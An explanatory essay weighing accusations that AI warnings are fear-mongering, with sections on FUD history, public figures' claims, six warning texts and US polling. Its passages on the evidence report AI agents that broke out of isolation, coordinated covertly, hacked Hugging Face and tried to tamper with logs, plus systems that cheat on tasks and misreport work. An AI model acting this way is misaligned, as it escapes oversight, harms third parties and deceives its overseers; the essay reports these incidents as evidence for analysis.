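# Is opposition to AI driven by fear-mongering? The accusation and the evidence

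## The accusation of fear-mongering and the claims it contains

Many Americans are wary of artificial intelligence (AI). Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that 57% of respondents to a March 2026 NBC poll said AI's risks were not worth its potential benefits. Some business leaders, investors and officials attribute this wariness to fear-mongering, which means spreading alarm that the speaker knows, or should know, to be exaggerated, usually for gain. They say researchers, charities and a few AI companies have held the technology back by frightening people with talk of mass unemployment and human extinction. Other critics blame the industry itself for spreading fear. They argue that companies call their products terrifying to sell them or to keep regulators busy with the wrong problem.

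An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both build frontier models. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe.

### FUD: the history of a charge

The computer industry has long called this kind of tactic FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. The phrase was in print by the 1920s, but its technology sense dates from 1975. The engineer Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to found a rival computer maker, used it for what IBM's salesmen instilled in customers who were considering an Amdahl machine. The salesman does not have to prove that the other product is bad, because a vague worry is enough to send a cautious buyer back to the familiar supplier.

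In the 1990s people used the term FUD mostly about Microsoft. Caldera, a small software company, sued Microsoft in 1996 and accused it of anti-competitive practices, including spreading FUD and announcing products that did not exist. Microsoft settled in 2000 for $280 million. By 2004 IBM, the first company accused of FUD, was using the term in court against the SCO Group.

In all these cases the word came from an opponent. Hardly anyone applies it to their own conduct. One of the few exceptions is an internal memo at Caltex Australia, a petrol company, which proposed using FUD to shake its franchisees' confidence and so get a better deal from them. Someone leaked the memo, an Australian Senate inquiry took it up, and senior managers replied that it did not reflect company principles. An accuser would ideally have evidence like this memo, in which the speaker states the intention.

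The term FUD fits AI awkwardly because the head of an AI company who warns of catastrophe casts doubt on the kind of product his own company sells, whereas IBM's salesmen cast doubt on a competitor's machine. Anyone who calls such a warning FUD has to explain his motive, and the accusers do not agree on one.

### Huang, Sacks and Trump

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of the AI industry and would lose sales if the industry grew more slowly. In January 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, he said that "very well-respected people" had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". According to the technology news site TechSpot, he argued that when 90% of the messaging is about pessimism and the end of the world, people shrink from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that companies should not ask governments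 for more regulation, and that the intentions of those who do are "deeply conflicted".

Huang named nobody, but TechSpot took him to mean Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei had forecast that AI could remove about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Huang had said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. They had also clashed over US limits on exports of advanced chips. Anthropic wanted tighter limits, which restrict where Nvidia can sell. Huang's position in January was fairly mild. He complained mainly about the effect of the warnings, and conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

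His position had hardened by September, when he put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0% and called predictions of an AI catastrophe by that year "irresponsible" in a CBS interview reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). He reasoned that because the people issuing the warnings are also building the technology, "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He still accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate and wanted companies to assign engineers to them.

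A few days later Huang told the interviewer Ezra Klein that such predictions were "hurtful" and that doomers had a "horrible" track record. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, adds that Huang worried that young people might skip college because they expect AI to take the jobs. Klein had asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who puts the chance of societal collapse from AI at 10% to 20%. Huang objected that the figure had no basis in research. Hinton himself had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess".

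On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they regulate, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. Sacks held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. His firm, Craft Ventures, invests in start-ups.

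He was answering "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee notes in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

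A month later Sacks had widened the charge from one company to a network he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the idea to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She attributes more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors from effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use data and reason to do the most good.

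To show that this "propaganda money" had changed minds, Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics, labour markets and much else, and any of these differences could have produced the same gap.

In September 2026 Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The researcher Jacob Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). On their podcast, Sacks and his co-hosts raised the possibility of a "psyop", a planned psychological operation, and linked it to the coming elections and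 to competition from open-source AI.

Trump made a similar accusation on 14 September, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. In his posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said the conspiracy pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He has a political stake in the matter because, as Basu (2026) observes in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he now treats the AI boom, with its construction sites and rising share prices, as his own.

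Trump was slightly less absolute when he spoke by telephone to a technology conference that day. He said "We have to be careful", but did not think that was a reason to stop an industry. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* also reports that two months later his own AI task force met to discuss how to get banks and energy firms to report AI-powered cyberattacks.

The three men support one another in public but give conflicting accounts of the motive. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation because it would protect the company from smaller rivals. Trump assumes regulation would hurt the companies, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Huang holds that the companies do not want more law and are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Different companies could have different motives, but the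 three were speaking of much the same few people. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin the companies, that is a reason to think the executives mean what they say.

### The companies as the source of fear

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, thinks the AI industry itself creates the fear. AlgorithmWatch works on harms that automated systems already cause, so it competes with people who warn of extinction for politicians' attention. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco companies, which met in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research whenever science went against them. While the tobacco companies cast doubt on a present danger, he argues, AI executives publicize a future one, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look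 minor and makes the executives' companies look like the only ones able to control the technology they built.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then observed one. By that September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of existential risk, and some months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but AI models also improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, and that alone could have changed officials' concerns. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

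Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar argument in a BBC article from spring 2026. She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that they hide environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Bender has a book to sell on the subject, *The AI Con*, written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, interviewed them both.

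El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026), a Spanish reprint of the BBC article, also cites Shannon Vallor, an ethicist at the University of Edinburgh. She argues that people who come to see a technology as almost supernaturally dangerous feel powerless and turn to the companies as their only protectors. The occasion was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was skilled at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic responded with posts in which other organisations supported its account of what Mythos could do.

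Some writers think the purpose is simply to make money. Paris Marx, who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. AI companies also make this kind of accusation against each other. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's direct competitor OpenAI, dismissed the restrictions on Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Fast Company points out that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it.

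Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a dilemma for AI companies. When a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see hypocrisy or marketing. If it had kept quiet, they could have compared it to a tobacco company. If both warning and silence would count as proof of bad faith, then neither is evidence of it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

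The accusation bundles together four claims:

1. Opposition to AI comes from frightening messages.
2. Those messages have slowed deployment.
3. The messages overstate the danger.
4. The people who spread them do not believe them.

Any of these could be true while the others are false.

A survey experiment, which shows randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers, is the most direct way to test whether messages cause opposition. The claim gains support if people who read an extinction warning become more hostile to AI than people who read something neutral, and stay that way, and it loses support if the groups barely differ. Polls that ask people what worries them also help. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, and that these are not the fears the billionaire donors talk about.

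His objection only partly succeeds, because a forecast of mass unemployment is also frightening, and Amodei made a famous one. Bender and Hanna are a clearer counterexample. Their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, is as hostile to extinction warnings as it is to AI products. In December 2025 it mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for falling for "Doomer Gloom". Surveys are needed to estimate how many opponents of AI share their views.

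The claim about deployment is distinct from claims about development and adoption. Development means building AI models, and a laboratory slows it by pausing a training run. Deployment means putting the models and their data centres into service, and a town slows it by refusing a permit for a data centre. Adoption means the use of the models by people and firms, and a hospital slows it by deciding against a chatbot. To show that fear slowed deployment, an accuser would have to establish that less came into service than otherwise would have, identify the refused permits or withheld funds responsible, and establish that the people who decided did so because of the warnings rather than, say, the price of electricity.

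A shift in opinion alone does not establish those steps. Fast Company reported that opinions of AI worsened in Quinnipiac surveys while its use rose. Huang's January 2026 claim that fear drives away investment is easier to check than most because investment figures exist.

Whether the warnings overstate the danger depends on how dangerous AI is, not on anyone's motives. Extinction is a poor test case because a low probability is hard to refute. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain year, another gives 0%, and no catastrophe happens by then. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and the second gave it a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if the other is true, is 0.9, so the outcome barely favours either forecast. A catastrophe would refute the 0% forecast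 outright, so a forecast of zero needs more support than a forecast of 10%.

Warnings that name a date and an observable event make better tests. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is one such warning. Another is his worry, in a September essay quoted by ABC News, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet".

The remaining question is whether the speakers believe what they say. A memo like the one at Caltex would be strong evidence of insincerity, as would private remarks that contradict the public ones. Acts that cost the speaker a lot of money would be evidence of sincerity. An interest in the outcome proves little by itself, since sincere people have interests too. Huang, Sacks, Trump and Bender all have something to gain from being believed, but that doesn't show that any of them is lying.

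### Accuracy, sincerity and effect

Whether a warning is accurate doesn't depend on whether the speaker believes it, but people on both sides are quick to conclude that opponents who have a motive are wrong.

| | The warning is accurate | The warning is exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | Honest and correct alarm | Honest mistake |
| **The speaker does not believe it** | A cynic who happens to be right | Deliberate fear-mongering |

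Sacks places Anthropic in the bottom right-hand corner. The science writer Philip Ball also thinks the extinction story is the industry's invention, but his view falls elsewhere. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that the technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it, which would make them wrong but sincere. *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, leans towards the bottom left. It treats the Mythos announcement as a sales pitch but calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling", because the model had found unknown flaws in several operating systems.

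Fear-mongering includes raising alarm that the speaker should have known was exaggerated. A sincere person who ignored good contrary evidence would be guilty of it, but one who weighed the evidence carefully and got it wrong would not. So Huang's complaint that the predictions are unscientific matters even if every executive he has in mind is sincere.

The effect of a warning is also a separate question from its accuracy and honesty. An accurate and honest warning may terrify people and halt construction, while a cynical invention may have no effect. Huang's worry about students who give up on college is only about effect. If AI does eliminate the jobs they would have trained for, they will have benefited from the warning that put them off.

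## What the warnings say

Warnings that machines might escape human control are older than the AI industry. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's prediction that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". None of the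 three had an AI product to sell or a competitor to hurt, so commercial motives cannot explain where the idea came from, though they might explain why companies repeat it now.

### Six modern texts

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

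The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 call for a moratorium. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

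The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is a long review of published research. Bengio chaired the group of more than 100 experts who prepared it, and about 30 governments backed it. The report covers fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control over AI. It describes where experts disagree and recommends no particular policy.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its first 1,134 signatories worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of these, 267 had withheld their names, according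 to a copy of that day's list saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to slow down now. On 28 September, 22 researchers published the most detailed of the six texts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) returns to Good's idea with data. The 22 researchers include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Olson (2026) covered the paper for Axios the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

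| Text | Who wrote or signed it | Harm named | Probability and date | Evidence offered | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Researchers and company heads | Extinction | None | None | Make the risk a global priority |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | More than 50,000 signatories | From economic obsolescence to extinction | No probability; companies aim to build it within a decade | The companies' stated goals | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it |
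| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Bengio and more than 100 experts | Misuse, malfunctions, job losses, loss of control | No agreed probability | A review of published research | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | "Emerging risks" of automated AI research | None | The companies' belief that automation may be close | Tools for slowing down |
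| Amodei, September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | No probability for the internet takeover he fears could be possible in 6 to 12 months | A cyberattack by AI agents; faster AI progress | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinated limits |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | 22 researchers | Society outpaced, loss of control, erosion of checks on power | No probability of catastrophe; months-long AI research projects automated by mid-2028 | Economic estimates, company figures, the same cyberattack | Reporting, audits, limits on scaling up, emergency plans |

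FUD, as IBM's salesmen practised it, had four features: the worry was vague, it came without evidence, it targeted a competitor, and the remedy was to buy from IBM, which didn't help the customer find out whether the danger had been real. The six texts differ a good deal on each feature, and some vary from one passage to the next.

### Vagueness

The Statement on AI Risk is the vaguest of the six. Its signatories warn of extinction without explaining how AI would cause it, when, or how likely it is. The statement is a single sentence, which leaves little room for detail, and it was meant to show how many experts shared the concern. But like IBM's customers, a reader who sees only that sentence is left with an unspecified worry.

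Even a long warning can contain claims that nobody could check. Axios reports that Amodei wrote in a 38-page essay in January 2026, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but a claim that civilisation will change at some undefined date can hold attention and investment for years because it is nearly impossible to verify in the present. The paper mainly criticises promises, though it counts existential dangers among the uncertainties that keep the hype going. The criticism fits the word "superintelligence" fairly well, because nobody has a test that covers essentially all mental tasks.

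In September Amodei was much more specific. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially costing hundreds of billions of dollars. This is harder to test than it looks, because he was predicting a capability, not an attack. If no takeover happens by September 2027, the agents may have lacked the ability, or safeguards may have stopped them from using it. Someone would have to measure what the agents could do to tell which.

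The warnings mostly omit the percentages that annoyed Huang. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity does not appear in the main text of the paper he co-wrote, which calls the severe outcomes uncertain without giving a probability. Leaving out an estimate protects the paper from the charge of inventing a number, but it also leaves policymakers unable to tell whether "uncertain" means one chance in three or one in a thousand.

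### Evidence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work informed Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex", was early to complain about the evidence. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), she wrote that the March 2023 letter had no clear argument, no evidence that large language models posed an existential risk, and no account of what a pause would cost. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects similar objections from researchers who work on present harms such as discrimination. They say that people who warn of extinction leave out how it would happen, assign it probabilities without evidence, and draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. The paper also records the other side's reply that calling a concern fear-mongering is a way of avoiding the argument.

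The objections fit the texts of 2023 well, but by 2026 people issuing warnings could cite an actual incident. In July OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published accounts of the incident.

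The attack is good evidence that agents can jointly exceed their instructions and try to hide it, but weaker evidence for a takeover of the internet. Amodei's argument depends on the agents becoming far more capable within a year while remaining just as unruly, and only the unruliness has been observed. He concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

Chan and colleagues base their case for sudden acceleration on the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, better software amounts to a larger and faster research staff, which then produces better software. If *r* is below 1, discoveries get harder more quickly than the staff grows, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and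 above 1 it accelerates.

The values come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about 18 months.

The paper goes through the many obstacles that might prevent an explosion driven by software alone. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but it is unclear whether they do. The paper offers only indirect evidence that tasks that resist automation can be overcome as an obstacle, and no direct evidence that slow steps can be, such as training runs that take three months or more. It also acknowledges that today's systems cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and fail at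 some debugging that experienced researchers can do. These disclosures set it apart from IBM's salesmen, who did not tell customers when an Amdahl machine would be safe to buy.

The paper is less convincing on how much AI research is already automated, since the figures come from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI's share of its approved code had passed 80% by May 2026. Clark co-wrote both the paper and the Anthropic report.

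The passage on extinction is the part of the warning that frightens people most, and it has the least support. The authors describe AI systems that might form networks outside their operators' control and say the result could be, "at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity", but they leave out the steps in between. They cite the International AI Safety Report and a 2024 article in *Science*. Both list Bengio and Hinton among their contributors, so the citations are less independent than they look.

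The companies' promises have the same weakness. Amodei's September essay opens with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but it gives no better support for this than for the botnet. The essay and the July letter both begin with the benefits. A salesman spreading FUD about a rival's machine would not do that, though it would suit the kind of advertising Paris Marx describes, in which the product's danger is presented as proof of its power.

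### Rivals as the target

Most of the company people who signed these texts were casting doubt on their own products. The heads of three leading laboratories did so in 2023. Staff from four competing companies signed the July 2026 letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories argue that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Future of Life Institute does not sell an AI model.

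Amodei's essay is harder to defend against the accusation. His main example is an accident at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, although he adds that it shouldn't be dismissed as one company's failure and that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He is less generous to foreign rivals. He wants a slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists measures he backs, including keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and acting against unauthorised distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

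Anthropic had taken a similar position that summer. The software developer Simon Willison notes that it did not sign an industry letter in favour of openness. It published its own statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the statement, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models.

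Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper is partisan, but its point that these measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors is correct. They may also be sensible security policy. By this criterion, the passages about China resemble FUD more than any others in the six texts.

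Chan and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed rules could let a government "slow R&D at all but a favored company". This is close to what Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting. Clark, whose essay provoked the accusation, is a co-author of the paper.

### Remedies that an outsider could check

A remedy is checkable if an outsider could later tell whether anyone had carried it out. Nobody could tell whether something had been made a "global priority". A ban on superintelligence is easier to check, but the Future of Life Institute's text does not specify who decides when scientists agree or how much public support is enough to lift it.

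The employees asked for even less than a ban. Reece (2026) quotes their sentence that society "may need the option to buy time", and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". An outsider could check whether Washington supports such an effort, but the employees left open what would make a slowdown necessary, which may be how people at four competing companies agreed on a text.

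Amodei's first proposal is easy to check. He wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what the others did, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. His outline of how companies in democratic countries would then limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress" gives no figure. The November essay adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also rejects a halt and holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which seems inconsistent with an aim of frightening people away from AI.

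Chan and colleagues want companies to report specific quantities to governments and auditors, such as the share of research contributions made by AI systems, efficiency gains, and incidents involving internal systems. An auditor could check all of these. Several of their other requests are less specific, such as the request that countries clarify "whether and how they would deter another actor" from scaling up automated research.

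The International AI Safety Report fails this test because it makes no recommendations. Its mandate was to review the science and leave policy to governments, so the failure reflects a limitation of the test more than a flaw in the report.

The March 2023 letter, by contrast, proposed a remedy that was easy to check. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They specified a threshold and a duration, and everyone could see that no pause followed. But a checkable remedy can still be a poor one, and Amodei now writes that the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

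### Jobs, children, fraud and electricity

Many warnings about AI have nothing to do with extinction, and most of the people who make them are not part of Sacks's network of donors and institutes. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using AI-generated text, images and voices for financial fraud. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, projected in April 2025 that data centres would more than double their electricity use by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. These warnings concern specific harms and are based on ordinary evidence, namely complaints, criminal cases and meter readings. Academic researchers have made similar warnings for years about discrimination and the treatment of workers.

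Warnings about jobs also come from inside the industry. The best known is Amodei's forecast for entry-level office work. Employees have also warned about military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed a letter against loosening limits on it. They did so after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories wanted their own employers to refuse the same terms.

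Some texts combine the two kinds of warning. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies listed inequality, misinformation and human extinction in a single sentence, as if they belonged on one scale. The evidence for the first two is much better than for the last, but a reader could easily come away equally confident in all three warnings.

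The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also moves from specific incidents to a very broad, though conditional, conclusion. It begins with reports of AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It then says that "the essential systems that keep our society running" are at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep models under control.

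### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe

Huang claims that 90% of the messaging is devoted to pessimism and the end of the world, which a researcher could test by counting. Pedersen (2024) made a similar count in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*. She searched The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, and The Economist for articles that mentioned ChatGPT up to 20 May 2023. Of the 91 she found, 55 related to education, and she and an assistant checked these for exaggerated themes.

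"Vulnerability, fear, and existential risk" appeared in 19 of the 55 articles, or 35%, and impending job loss in 18. The most common theme, in 27 articles, was the overwhelming scope of what AI could do. An article could contain several themes, so fear and job loss together covered at most 37 articles, or 67%. At most 35% of the articles were about extinction specifically, and the share was probably well below that, because the category also included more ordinary fears.

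Pedersen's count cannot refute Huang's claim. She studied two publications and one subject, and her search ended ten days before the Statement on AI Risk and more than two years before Huang spoke. He was also talking about messaging in general, which includes podcasts and social media. But her figures don't support his, and they come from a sample she examined specifically for hype.

The press can also make a warning more frightening than it was in the original. Axios took its headline about a closing window for action from the last sentence of Chan and colleagues' paper, which also has several pages on obstacles that might prevent an explosion. To test Huang's figure properly, someone would have to code a random sample of 2026 coverage, separating extinction from jobs, fraud and electricity.

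## Opinion surveys of the public and of AI researchers

If frightening warnings turned Americans against AI, worry should have risen after the warnings spread, and people should worry about the kinds of harm the warnings described. Finding neither pattern would be strong evidence against the accusation, though finding both would not prove it.

### Worry since 2021

Most surveys about AI capture a single moment, which makes it hard to follow changes in opinion, according to Our World in Data. One exception is a question that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Of the 3,488 adults asked in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S.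 are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly moved since. The warnings continued throughout that time, so if they were steadily persuading people, the national figure should have kept rising. Someone who blames the warnings could answer that, by mid-2023, the warnings had already persuaded everyone they were going to.

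That answer does not explain why, from 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. A national campaign of fear would have to have frightened the younger group while the older group became less concerned.

Fear of job losses is a more obvious explanation for young adults' concern. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, while their general concern about AI fell, so fear for jobs can't be the full explanation either.

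Gallup runs a survey series on AI with Bentley University. After the extinction warnings of 2023, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% that year to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In the 2026 survey, published before the warnings of September 2026, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly.

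Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, has survey data from before ChatGPT's release. It asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, such as job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse. About 33% chose the risks in 2020 and 49% in 2026. The risk statement does not mention extinction, so worry has also grown when people are asked about ordinary harms.

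### Where extinction ranks

On 9–13 October 2026, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked 2,545 adults about extinction and other risks from AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of respondents thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Extinction came last by a wide margin among the risks reported.

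| Risk from the growth of AI | Share who call it high |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

These figures limit how much of the hostility fear of extinction can explain. If everyone who sees a high risk of extinction also thinks AI is bad for society, they account for 33 of the 57 percentage points. The remaining 24 points, or about two-fifths of the people who think AI is bad, would come from people who do not see a high risk of extinction. The real proportion is probably larger, since some people may fear extinction and still think AI is good for society on balance.

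Hacking and unemployment top the list. This is a problem for Sacks's argument, because he blames donors concerned with existential risk. It is less of a problem for Huang's, because he also complains about predictions of job losses. Americans could have got these worries from Amodei, who has warned loudly about both, or from layoffs and news of the July cyberattack.

The five risks leave out misinformation, privacy and electricity bills. In a survey about technology in general by YouGov, a polling company, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy, and 41% that a technology would end the human race. The order would probably be similar for AI alone, but people may have been thinking of social media or nuclear weapons. The polls don't show how worry about electricity bills compares with worry about extinction.

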